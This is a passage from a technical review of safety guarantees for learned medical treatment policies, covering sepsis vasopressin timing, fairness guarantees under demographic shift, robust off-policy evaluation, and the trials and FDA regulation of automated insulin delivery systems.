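The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients in the validation data, while doctors started it in 31%. It would have done so a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, when patients were receiving a lower dose of norepinephrine. Its expected reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment had resembled the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this corresponds to a death rate of about 35%, which is a far more believable effect than the one estimated for the AI Clinician.

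The design removes several of the earlier weaknesses. The policy covers only when to start one drug, so it can differ from doctors' decisions in fewer ways than a policy that chooses among 25 actions every four hours. The records are more recent and include the pandemic. The results were also consistent across many hospitals, so a quirk of one record system is unlikely to explain them.

Confounding remains possible, because doctors may start vasopressin for reasons missing from the record. If doctors across the 227 hospitals share similar habits, the results from those hospitals would contain similar errors. The rule also differs greatly from practice, since at least 56% of patients would receive a drug that their doctors did not give them. Finally, the validation at other hospitals used past records, so it does not show whether the rule would work for future patients.

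Randomised trials avoid confounding, and two have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues cited a small Scandinavian trial, CLASSIC, whose results had suggested that less fluid was beneficial. The full CLASSIC trial, published in 2022, included about 1,550 patients with septic shock. After 90 days, 42.3% had died with restricted fluids and 42.1% with standard care. The American CLOVERS trial of 2023 was of similar size and compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid. Mortality was 14.0% in the group that received less fluid and 14.9% in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain.

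Neither trial tested the AI Clinician, which adapts doses to each patient. Such a policy can help even if changing everyone's doses in the same way does not. But the trials make a very large benefit less plausible, and they show why an estimate from records needs a prospective test.

### Evidence before and during use

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the necessary evidence in six steps:

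1. Doctors and others affected confirm that the states, actions and reward describe the real decision.
2. Researchers check whether the records can support the comparison, including the effects of confounding and of changing practice.
3. They estimate the policy's performance with several methods and report the uncertainty.
4. They test whether the result survives plausible changes in patients, practice and resources.
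5. They study the policy prospectively, at first perhaps without showing its advice to doctors.
6. After introduction, the hospital monitors the policy and withdraws or re-evaluates it if conditions change.

The ladder is one author's framework, based on a selective review of work up to 2025. It places confidence limits at the third step, and however narrow they are, they cannot replace the evidence required at later steps. The published evidence for the AI Clinician and the vasopressin rule includes parts of the fourth step, mainly tests at other hospitals. Zhao argues that validation should also cover different calendar years, staffing, treatment protocols and recording systems, and finds that healthcare has many learned policies but few prospective studies of them.

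The easiest of these tests is to split the records by date. Researchers could, for example, learn a policy from patients treated up to 2018 and evaluate it separately for each later year. A steady decline in estimated performance would be a clear warning. Finding no decline would be weaker evidence, because estimates for single years rest on even fewer matching patients, and a test on past years cannot cover future changes such as a new pandemic.

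A prospective study evaluates the learned policy together with the doctors who decide what to do with its advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined how intensive-care clinicians responded to recommendations based on the AI Clinician. Some ignored the advice, some relied on it and others accepted only part of it. Zhao therefore treats the doctor and the algorithm as a joint policy. The joint policy's performance can drift even if patients stay the same, for example if doctors gradually stop questioning the recommendations.

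Monitoring deaths after a policy is introduced would be a slow way to detect harm. Suppose mortality under the policy rises from 17% to 20% because patients have changed. A hospital that tests for a difference from 17% at the usual 5% level would need about 1,280 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At the rate of suitable admissions in the Boston data, that would take about eleven months, plus 90 days to learn whether the last patients survived. About 38 additional patients would have died by then. Changes in the recommended doses, the mix of patient states or how often doctors override the advice would show up sooner, but the hospital would have to decide whether to suspend the policy before it knew whether anyone had been harmed.

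## Guarantees for a changed mix of patients

A hospital can sometimes predict how its mix of patients will change. A clinic that takes over the care of residents at several nursing homes, for example, knows that its patients will be older. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms, called Shifty, that use such knowledge to extend the Seldonian guarantee. Under that guarantee, an algorithm returns no solution unless it can show with high confidence that harm stays within a limit.

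Shifty is for classifiers, which make one prediction per person, not for policies that make a sequence of decisions. It limits one kind of harm, unfairness, such as a high rate of false positives among women. But the arithmetic is the same for any harm whose rate differs between groups, so a treatment with one decision per patient can illustrate it.

### One policy in two age groups

Suppose a treatment policy harms 2% of younger patients and 8% of older ones, and the hospital accepts a rate of at most 5%. If a share q of the patients is older, the overall rate is

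2% × (1 − q) + 8% × q = 2% + 6% × q.

When 30% of patients are older, the rate is 3.8%, and when 60% are older, it is 5.6%. The rate stays within the limit as long as no more than half the patients are older.

The same calculation works for comparing a new plan with the doctor's. In the first section's example, the new plan scored 2 points higher in mild cases and 3 points lower in severe ones, so its average is higher as long as fewer than 40% of cases are severe.

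A doctor might object that the policy harms 8% of older patients whatever the mix. The policy would fail in every clinic if the 5% limit applied to each age group separately. Separate limits are stricter, but they remove the need to predict the mix. Shifty accepts several constraints at once, so a user could impose both an overall limit and a limit for each age group.

### When the new shares are known

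In the simpler of Shifty's two settings, the user knows each group's share of future patients. Giguere and colleagues assume that only these shares change, so the joint distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes within each group stays the same. If group k makes up a share pₖ of the old data and will make up qₖ of future patients, each recorded outcome from that group gets the weight qₖ/pₖ.

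In the example, a move from 30% to 60% older patients gives each older patient a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and each younger patient a weight of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. A record of 1,000 patients might contain 24 harmed patients among 300 older ones and 14 among 700 younger ones. The weighted rate is (24 × 2 + 14 × 0.57)/1,000 = 5.6%, which is the harm rate expected with the new mix.

The weights are slightly more complicated if the constraint concerns only some people, such as the false-positive rate among women. The relevant shares are then those among women who should have received a negative prediction. If ξ stands for membership of this class, the weight is

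Pr(ξ | k) qₖ / [Pr(k | ξ) Σ Pr(ξ | j) qⱼ],

where the sum runs over all groups j. The old data supply every term except the future shares. The proof treats these terms as known, although in practice an analyst has to estimate them too.

Like the Seldonian regression algorithm, Shifty tests its candidate on separate data. It applies the t-test to the weighted outcomes to get an upper limit on future harm. For the 1,000 patients above, the unweighted test has a 95% upper limit of 3.8% + 1.0% = 4.8%, so the policy passes. With weights for a clinic with 60% older patients, the limit is 5.6% + 1.6% = 7.2%, and Shifty would return No Solution Found. The margin is larger because the weighted estimate depends mostly on the 300 older patients.

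### When only a range is known

Usually nobody knows the future shares exactly, so in the second setting the user gives a range for each group, such as 25% to 45% older patients. Shifty calculates the upper limit on harm for the mixes within these ranges and compares the highest limit with the permitted harm.

Unlike the diabetes algorithm, which divided δ among its 27 plans, this algorithm doesn't have to divide δ among the mixes, because the future clinic has only one true mix. If that mix lies within the range, its upper limit is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, and the highest limit is at least as large. Finding the highest limit is simple for two groups but harder for many. Giguere and colleagues use a numerical optimiser, so the guarantee also requires that the optimiser finds the worst mix.

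Uncertainty in the estimated harm rates narrows the range of acceptable patient mixes. If the rates were known exactly, the policy in the example would be acceptable with up to 50% older patients. The table shows the highest share of older patients at which the policy would pass a 95% test if the recorded harm rates were exactly 2% for younger patients and 8% for older ones, and 30% of the recorded patients were older.

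| Patients in the test data | Highest share of older patients that passes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 48% |

With data from 1,000 patients, the policy passes the safety test for a clinic like the one that supplied the data, but even a small change in the mix of patients could make it fail. The 300 older patients are too few to show whether their true rate is 8% or more than 10%. A group absent from the old data is a bigger problem, because reweighting can't replace missing outcomes.

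### Changes within a group

The reasoning fails if the harm rate within a group changes. Suppose the rate among older patients rises from 8% to 12%. With 45% older patients, overall harm is 6.5% instead of the predicted 4.7%. The highest acceptable share of older patients falls from 50% to 30%, so even the original mix is at the limit. More data from earlier patients would only make the estimate of the old 8% rate more precise.

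As with unrecorded insulin sensitivity, a group's rate can change only because its make-up changes. If half the older group is under 80 with a harm rate of 5%, and half is over 80 with a rate of 11%, the group's average is 8%. The average rises to 9.5% if three quarters of the group are later over 80. The analyst can prevent this by dividing patients into narrower age groups, but each group then contains fewer patients, so its rate is less certain. Adding frailty, kidney function and previous treatment would multiply the number of groups and soon leave some of them nearly empty.

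### Tests on census and student data

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census data and on the entrance-exam scores and later grades of Brazilian university students. They compared it with several existing algorithms, including Seldonian ones whose guarantees assume the population stays the same. The existing algorithms sometimes returned unfair models after a shift, but Shifty did not. It rarely returned No Solution Found when it had a reasonable amount of data, and with enough data its models were as accurate as those without a fairness guarantee.

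In these experiments, the researchers resampled a fixed population with group shares they chose, so the assumption that only those shares change was true by design. This is the right way to check the statistics, but it provides no evidence that real populations change this way.

Two replications support the guarantee more strongly than the claim about accuracy. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original code and found that the guarantee held. They could not confirm that it involves no loss of accuracy, partly because Shifty and the other algorithms are hard to compare when they use different optimisation methods. In the second replication, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) added another data set and another type of classifier. Shifty again returned no unfair models, with a loss of about 3% in accuracy. They did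 not find enough evidence that more data prevents Shifty from returning No Solution Found.

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) points out that the safety test works with any method of training a classifier. According to Buchner and colleagues, however, the published code uses only one optimiser, which needs more time and larger data sets than common alternatives.

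### From a changed mix to changed transitions

For a treatment with many steps, an analyst could multiply each patient's importance weight by qₖ/pₖ. This replaces the starting-state factor in the first section's formula for the probability of a record, but the factor for the change in how patients respond, P′/P, remains unknown.

*Robust* evaluation doesn't try to calculate this factor. Instead, the analyst specifies a set of transition models that might be true in future and calculates the policy's performance under the worst of them. For a policy π, the worst-case value of state s is

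V(s) = Σ π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ min Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where the first sum runs over doses a, the second over next states s′, and the minimum over the allowed transition probabilities P. If the true model belongs to the set, the policy will perform at least this well.

Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, build such a set around the recorded data. Their motivating example is a medicine tested on young, healthy people and later given to the elderly. They note that the earlier confidence intervals they review for off-policy evaluation assume the environment stays the same.

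Their method is *distributionally robust*, meaning the set contains all probability distributions within some distance of the recorded one. They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distance between two states is their difference in glucose, a radius of 2 mg/dL allows every patient's next glucose level to be 2 mg/dL lower than recorded, or 5% of patients' levels to be 40 mg/dL lower while the others stay the same.

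A Wasserstein set can include outcomes that never occurred in the data. This is an advantage over the t-test and the wild bootstrap when harm is rare, but the user must still include severe lows among the possible states.

The method also avoids the huge products of importance weights that long treatments produce. It uses the ratio w(s) of how often the new policy π visits state s to how often the old policy β visited it. The weight of a recorded decision is then w(s) × π(a | s)/β(a | s), however many decisions came before it. The analyst has to estimate w(s) from the data, and errors in the transition model cause errors in this estimate. The method therefore looks for the worst-case transitions and calculates w(s) from them.

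The radius of the set has to cover error from both chance variation in a finite record and future change. Wang, Gao and Zha derive suitable radii for chance variation. Someone has to choose the radius for future change, because no one can tell from the old data how different future patients will be.

The theory makes two other assumptions that are doubtful in medicine. It assumes that all the recorded patients followed one fixed transition model, so it allows for change after the data were collected but not during collection. It also assumes that under either policy, patients would keep returning to every state in the long run, but patients cannot recover from death or permanent organ damage.

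### How small errors accumulate

A small error in each transition can become a large one over a long treatment. Suppose the records indicate a 0.1% daily risk of a permanent complication, and the allowed set includes risks up to 0.15%. The difference on any one day is one patient in 2,000, but over a year 30.6% of patients would have the complication at the recorded risk and 42.2% at the higher one. A guarantee for the year has to allow for almost 12 more patients in every hundred.

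*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) proves a related bound for a single policy that has to work in many similar environments. Two numbers, α and β, limit how much the environments differ. (This β is not the doctors' policy.) At each step, the learned policy may lose up to 2α + 3β because of these differences, so over H steps the loss may reach

2αH + 3βH.

With α = β = 0.01, this is 0.7 for the 14 steps of an average sepsis stay in the Boston data and 18 for a year of daily decisions. It can accumulate even faster, as in the bound on drifting performance from the section on insulin sensitivity, which contains the square of the treatment length. Long treatments therefore need much narrower sets than short ones, or more frequent checks of the patient's response.

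### New patients from the same population

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different problem, in which a policy works well for the patients used to develop it but may fail for the next patient, even if the population stays the same. The paper treats each environment, which in medicine would be a patient, as one draw from a distribution of decision processes. It presents algorithms that guarantee safety, under various definitions, for new draws from that distribution.

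The sample size is therefore the number of patients, not the number of days. Fifty patients with 180 days of records each provide 9,000 days of data, but only fifty examples of how patients differ. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 0.17 for fifty independent patients. An analyst who mistook the 9,000 days for independent draws would calculate a margin of 0.013 and be far too confident about the next patient.

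The analyst also has to estimate how well the policy works for each of the fifty patients. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates a lower limit on performance for each sampled task from a finite number of test runs, then extends the result to new tasks. The paper reports that these guarantees are informative at realistic sample sizes. Test runs are easy to obtain in a simulator, but a hospital would have to give real patients the unproven policy or estimate the policy's results from data on other treatments, which would widen the margins.

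The guarantee holds only if new patients come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If 30% of the sampled patients are older, it applies to the next patient at a clinic with the same mix, but not at a clinic where 60% are older. It also assumes that each patient is a single fixed decision process, so it allows for differences between patients but not for changes as a patient ages.

### Too pessimistic or too narrow

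Stating the range explicitly lets others inspect it. A doctor may have no opinion on whether a dosing plan's performance follows a sum of sine waves, as SPIN assumes, but can judge whether a clinic is likely to have more than 45% older patients. If the doctor disagrees with the range, the analyst can repeat the calculation with a different one.

The usual objection to worst-case guarantees is that they are too pessimistic to be useful. Many robust methods make the calculation manageable by choosing the worst transitions separately for each state, a property called *rectangularity*. Suppose four states of illness each contribute 2 points to a policy's harm rate of 8%, and any one of them, but only one at a time, could rise to 3 points. The true worst case is 9%. A rectangular set cannot include the "one at a time" restriction, so it allows all four states to worsen together, which gives a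 worst case of 12%. The policy then fails a 10% limit, even though its true harm rate would never exceed 9%, and the hospital keeps its existing treatment, which may be worse.

The opposite objection is that the set may not contain the change that actually occurs. Zhao warns that a mathematical worst case then gives "false comfort", and recommends basing the set on observed or clinically plausible change. In the age example, even a range of 0% to 100% for the share of older patients excludes a rise in their harm rate from 8% to 12%, because the range only covers changes in the mix of patients.

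I think the second objection is more serious for safety, because you can see from the result that it is too pessimistic, but not that a kind of change was left out.

### Who could set the range

A hospital's statisticians could use its admission records to find each patient group's lowest and highest monthly share of admissions over the past decade, then widen that range to account for population forecasts and known plans, such as a new geriatric ward. Doctors would have to choose the groups, because they know which characteristics affect the response to treatment.

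A policy's developer could publish all the patient mixes for which the policy passes the test, and each hospital could check whether its own mix is among them. The developer then wouldn't have to predict every hospital's mix. The 95% guarantee still holds for a given hospital, as long as the hospital's mix does not depend on chance results in the test data. This approach fits Zhao's recommendation that a study should state the region in which a policy remains acceptable. A regulator could ask for the same information before approving the policy.

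A range for the transition probabilities is much harder to set. An analyst could estimate them for each hospital and year in a large database and use the differences as a guide. Some of these differences would be due to chance, especially in small hospitals, and would make the range too wide. The differences also reflect only past variation in care and patients, so doctors would have to add plausible changes they have not yet seen, such as a new infection.

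Once the policy is in use, the hospital can check the patient mix without waiting for outcomes. Suppose the policy passed the safety test for mixes with up to 43% older patients, and 100 of the next 200 patients admitted are older. The 95% lower confidence limit for the true share is about 44%, so the hospital has good evidence that the guarantee no longer applies.

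## Automated insulin delivery in use: devices, trials and regulators

Many people with type 1 diabetes already let an algorithm choose most of their insulin doses. These closed-loop systems adjust to poor sleep, infections and growth mainly through frequent feedback from a glucose sensor. The evidence that they are safe comes largely from clinical trials.

### How three systems choose a dose

A closed-loop system's software sends the pump a new command about every five minutes. The pump delivers *basal* insulin steadily for the body's needs between meals, and boluses for meals and high glucose. Three well-known systems are Tandem's Control-IQ, Medtronic's MiniMed 780G (which runs the SmartGuard algorithm), and Beta Bionics' iLet.

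Control-IQ starts from basal rates that the patient and doctor have programmed, and predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. While the predicted value is within a target range, the pump delivers the programmed rate. It reduces the rate if the prediction is at or below the range, and can add a correction bolus if the prediction is too high. The FDA (2026) has published a summary of the current version, Control-IQ+.

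SmartGuard relies less on programmed rates. According to the summary published by the FDA (2025), it needs at least two days of the patient's insulin totals before it can start, and then keeps adapting to the patient's needs. iLet needs only the patient's weight to start. Its three parallel controllers, for basal insulin, corrections and meals, all adapt to the patient. Beta Bionics calls this "lifelong adaptive learning" in the summary published by the FDA (2023).

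| | Control-IQ+ | SmartGuard | iLet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings before use | Weight, total daily insulin, basal rates, carbohydrate ratio, correction factor | Carbohydrate ratio, duration of insulin action, glucose target | Weight |
| Target glucose (mg/dL) | 112.5–160, or 112.5–120 for sleep and 140–160 for exercise | 100, 110 or 120, or temporarily 150 | 110, 120 or 130 |
| Meals | User enters carbohydrate | User enters carbohydrate | User announces a usual, larger or smaller amount |

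Dose limits protect patients if a sensor reading or an estimate is wrong. iLet gives at most 3 units at once in response to the sensor, and at most 11.5 units of basal insulin an hour. The corresponding limits in an earlier version of Control-IQ were 6 and 15 units. Medtronic has a separate algorithm that can suspend insulin for 30 minutes to two hours when glucose is low or about to become low.

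These limits cap the dose however much the patient changes, but they don't cap the harm that dose can do. If one unit lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, a 3-unit bolus lowers it by 150 mg/dL. If the patient becomes twice as sensitive to insulin, the same bolus lowers it by 300 mg/dL.

When the sensor stops sending data, the system loses its feedback. After 20 minutes without data, Omnipod 5, a pump made by Insulet, gives no more than its preprogrammed basal insulin, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA device documents. iLet temporarily bases the basal dose on the patient's past requirements and lets the user enter fingerstick readings. Alarms alert the user to problems, and pumps such as Omnipod 5 also have a manual mode.

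This resembles SPIN's return to the doctor's plan and has the same weakness. The programmed rates may be badly out of date, because a patient has little reason to revise them during months when the pump is adjusting the doses.

### Feedback, adaptation and learning

Feedback lets even a fixed dosing rule respond to change. Suppose a pump gives 1.0 units of basal insulin an hour when glucose is at its target of 110 mg/dL, and raises or lowers the rate by 0.01 units an hour for each mg/dL above or below the target. An infection then raises the patient's need to 1.5 units an hour. Glucose rises to 160 mg/dL, where the pump supplies the extra 0.5 units an hour. The feedback prevents a much larger rise, but glucose stays 50 mg/dL above the target for as long as the infection lasts.

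A pump that also re-estimates the patient's daily needs would eventually raise its basal rate to 1.5 units, and glucose would return to 110. If the infection then ends and the need falls back to 1.0 units overnight, the adapted pump's rule would let glucose fall to 60 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Without adaptation, glucose would fall from 160 to 110. A real pump would probably suspend insulin before glucose reached 60, but the patient would depend on that safeguard until the estimate of daily needs came back down.

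The algorithm stays the same in both cases. Its state includes recent glucose readings and insulin totals, and the same state leads to the same dose. SPIN, by contrast, can replace the policy.

The distinction isn't sharp, since SPIN is also a fixed procedure if its state includes the patient's whole history. In practice, what the trials tested matters most. A trial of an adaptive pump also tests its adaptation, so the results include any harm the adaptation causes during the trial. If the manufacturer later changes how the pump adapts, the trial has not tested the new version.

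Medtronic updated the MiniMed 780G's algorithm to change how it calculates automatic correction boluses and "daily user adaptations", according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*. The pump can adapt to its user every day without new FDA approval, but Medtronic submitted the change in the method of adaptation for approval.

### A six-month trial of Control-IQ

The main trial of Control-IQ was the longest randomised closed-loop study at the time, according to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems*. The trial included 168 people aged 14 or over with type 1 diabetes. For six months, 112 of them used Control-IQ, and the other 56 used a pump and a glucose sensor without automatic dosing.

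The Control-IQ group's time in the target range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%. The original trial report gives an adjusted difference of 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 14 points. The Control-IQ group's time with low glucose also fell relative to the control group's.

This interval describes the average patient. The standard deviation between patients in the Control-IQ group was 12 percentage points, so if their results were roughly normally distributed, about 18% of them spent less than 60% of the time in range.

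The trial also provides limited evidence about rare harm. Nobody had a severe low, but the Control-IQ group contributed only 56 patient-years, so the true rate could still have been as high as about 5 severe lows per 100 patient-years.

*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, a larger study conducted after the device went on sale, analysed data from more than 9,000 people with 12 consecutive months of use. Their time in range rose by more than 10 percentage points within two weeks and stayed at that level all year. About 1% of readings were below 70 mg/dL, and the system was active for a median of 94% of the time.

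These results make a rapid loss of benefit unlikely for people who keep using the device. But the analysis left out people who stopped using it during the year, and they may include those for whom it worked worst. The study also had no control group.

### What a trial assumes about later patients

In a randomised trial, one group follows the new policy, so its outcomes do not need the weights that logged data require. Random assignment also avoids the confounding that affected the sepsis records. Both groups go through the same months, so a winter wave of influenza affects the comparison much less than it would a comparison with last year's patients.

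A trial can also capture changes that the treatment itself causes. If having fewer episodes of low blood glucose restores patients' warning symptoms after three weeks, a six-month trial includes most of the benefit. OPEN would have to infer this effect from the results of another policy. Neither approach can detect effects that take years to appear if the trial and the records are shorter than that.

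A trial's average result applies to later patients if their insulin needs vary in similar ways to the participants' needs, and if their devices and care are similar. This is a weaker assumption than a constant response to insulin, because the participants' needs varied during the trial and the pump responded. Each participant's six months, including any infections, is in effect one sample of what a patient may go through.

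The confidence interval accounts for chance differences between such samples, but not for a new kind of patient or a change that no participant experienced. A Seldonian bound has the same limitation, and it also requires the comparison between the two plans to stay the same over one patient's life.

### Pregnancy and birth

Pregnancy severely tests a system's ability to adapt. According to the American Diabetes Association's treatment standards, the daily insulin dose usually doubles by late pregnancy. In the first few days after birth, the need is often about half the pre-pregnancy level. A woman who used 40 units a day before pregnancy might therefore need 80 just before the birth and 20 just after it. The glucose target is also stricter during pregnancy, at 63 to 140 mg/dL.

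Two randomised trials tested closed-loop systems during pregnancy:

| | AiDAPT (2023) | CIRCUIT (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| System | CamAPS FX | Control-IQ |
| Women enrolled | 124 | 91 |
| Countries | United Kingdom | Canada and Australia |
| Period measured | 16 weeks to birth | 16 weeks to 34 weeks and 6 days |
| Gain in time in range | 10.5 points | 12.6 points |

*Technology advances in diabetes pregnancy* describes the AiDAPT trial, which assigned 61 women to a closed-loop system and 63 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The closed-loop group spent 68.2% of the time in the pregnancy glucose range, compared with 55.6% for the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 14).

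In CIRCUIT, the gain of 12.6 percentage points amounted to about three hours a day. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* reports that the Control-IQ group also spent less time above and below the range, and had no more severe lows than the control group. This is a good result for an algorithm whose normal target range extends to 160 mg/dL, well above the pregnancy limit. The two gains don't show which system is better, because the trials had different participants and measured different periods.

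The trials are good evidence that closed-loop treatment can handle a steep rise in insulin needs, but they don't show that the algorithm can do so alone. The trial protocol, *AiDAPT*, provided for the women's usual antenatal teams to help adjust insulin doses in both groups. If a team changes a pump's settings every few weeks, the policy being tested is the algorithm combined with the team's adjustments.

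The main results of CIRCUIT and AiDAPT don't cover the fall in insulin needs after birth, because CIRCUIT's measurement period ended about five weeks before a full-term birth and AiDAPT's ended at birth. AiDAPT participants could keep their devices during the hospital stay and for up to six months afterwards. *Automated insulin delivery during the first six months postpartum* (Lee, Collett and colleagues, 2025) reports on this period, which was studied in a planned extension of the trial.

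Researchers would have to analyse the first days separately to judge the response to the sudden fall. Three days are less than 2% of six months, so even several severe lows would barely change the six-month average.

A pump that adapts slowly is dangerous in those first days. If basal insulin makes up half the daily dose in the example above, a pump that kept the late-pregnancy basal rate would deliver about 13 units during an eight-hour night when the mother needed only 3. A seven-day average of her daily insulin needs would still be 71 units after the first day and 54 after the third, although she now needed 20. Until the average fell to her new needs, her safety would depend on the sensor and on the pump's ability to withhold insulin.

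Doctors know when the birth has happened, so they can prepare new settings in advance and switch to them that day. As with a recorded fever, adding the birth to the state makes an otherwise unexplained jump predictable. But if the sensor failed before anyone changed the settings, falling back to the old basal rates would be especially dangerous.

### What the FDA requires

When the FDA authorised Control-IQ in 2019, it created a device class for software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and commands a pump. Innolitics' *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* lists 20 authorisations in this class up to April 2026. Manufacturers of later devices could use the *510(k)* procedure, in which they show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Beta Bionics used Control-IQ as the comparison device for iLet, although iLet needs far fewer settings,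 and supported the comparison with a 13-week randomised trial of 440 people.

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers to provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic conditions of use. They must show that treatment stays safe when a sensor or pump loses its connection, and that the device records commands, alarms and malfunctions. The FDA can also require data collection after sale to look for rare harm.

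The requirement for representative data plays much the same role as the assumption of stationarity in a statistical guarantee. The manufacturer must justify a claim about the intended patients, but the data come from earlier patients. In 2019 the FDA warned that incorrect dose calculations and delays in insulin delivery could still occur, MobiHealthNews reported.

In April 2026 the FDA extended the approved uses of Tandem's Control-IQ+ to pregnancy with type 1 diabetes. Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system* (2026) describes it as the first commercially available system in the United States with this indication. Tandem did no new software tests for the application. The same dosing policy still needed new clinical evidence because the patients were different, so Tandem submitted CIRCUIT.

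A small change to the policy can also require a new application. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a version of Omnipod 5 that lets users choose a glucose target of 100 mg/dL, down from a previous minimum of 110. Insulet supported the application with a simulated trial, according to documents republished by Innolitics. The simulated results at 100 mg/dL met a *non-inferiority* criterion, meaning that they were not worse than real-world results at 110 by more than a set margin.

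Non-inferiority has the same form as SPIBB's guarantee, with the margin corresponding to ζ. The simulated trial also assumes that its virtual patients respond like future users. Real-world data at the old target can show whether the simulator reproduces past results, but they are weaker evidence about a target the pump had never offered.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer can make some changes without a new application if the FDA has already authorised a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for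 Medical Devices*, 2025).

A dosing algorithm could learn after sale in two ways. The manufacturer could retrain it on data from many users and send them the new version, or each pump could revise its own algorithm using one patient's data. For either kind of modification, a useful plan would have to state which parts of the algorithm may change, which data the retraining uses, what test a new version must pass and what happens if it fails. SPIN's safety test could be one such test, but approval of the plan would not make SPIN's forecast of the patient's trend any more reliable.

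The FDA's letter of August 2025 confirms that SmartGuard has an authorised plan but doesn't describe the planned changes, so it is not evidence for or against learning after sale. The plan evidently didn't cover every extension of the device's use, because Medtronic made a new submission to add adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA (2026) cleared that submission in January, again with a plan. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows no authorised plan for the 2026 version of Control-IQ+, and the FDA lists none for the iLet software cleared in September 2023.

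iLet's "lifelong adaptive learning" therefore didn't need such a plan. The adaptation was part of the algorithm that the FDA cleared. Cleared pumps do learn about their users in this limited sense, but this is no evidence that any of them may rewrite its own dosing algorithm.

The FDA's rule for these devices doesn't require a Seldonian-style bound on the probability of harm. A manufacturer could include such a bound in an application, but would still need appropriate clinical data. The clearance of Control-IQ+ for pregnancy relied on a randomised trial, and that of the new Omnipod 5 target relied on a simulated trial. Neither is evidence that the FDA has accepted a high-confidence guarantee, though two cases cannot establish that no regulator has ever done so.

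### Monitoring devices after sale

Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions and any deaths or serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They must also investigate and correct faults, through a recall if necessary. In 2024, for example, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could drain the pump's battery and stop insulin delivery. The FDA had received reports of more than 200 injuries.

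This reporting system works best for faults that users recognise, such as a pump shutting down. If a patient's insulin sensitivity changes and mild lows become slightly more frequent, the patient may blame exercise or a miscounted meal, and nobody files a report.

The FDA has begun to ask how to detect such gradual changes. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients and data inputs as possible causes of worse performance, and notes that tests on past data are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked manufacturers, hospitals and others what they measure after sale, what triggers a closer investigation and how they respond when performance declines. The comment period ended on 1 December 2025. The request imposed no new requirements.

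An insulin pump is easier to monitor than a sepsis treatment policy. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes provides 288 readings a day, and the effect of a dangerous dose usually appears within hours. A manufacturer could test these readings statistically for changes in individual patients and in groups.

The records are less useful for estimating how a different dosing policy would perform. A pump that always gives the same dose in the same state provides none of the random variation that importance sampling needs. Users choose different settings, but often for reasons that also affect their glucose, so comparisons between settings are confounded, as they are in the hospital records. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on simulations, new trials or small deliberate variations in dose.

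Monitoring also has to separate groups of users whose needs change in different ways. Suppose 90 of 9,000 users have recently given birth, and their average time with low glucose rises from 1% to 5%, almost an extra hour a day. The average for all users rises only from 1% to 1.04%, which a manufacturer could easily dismiss as chance.
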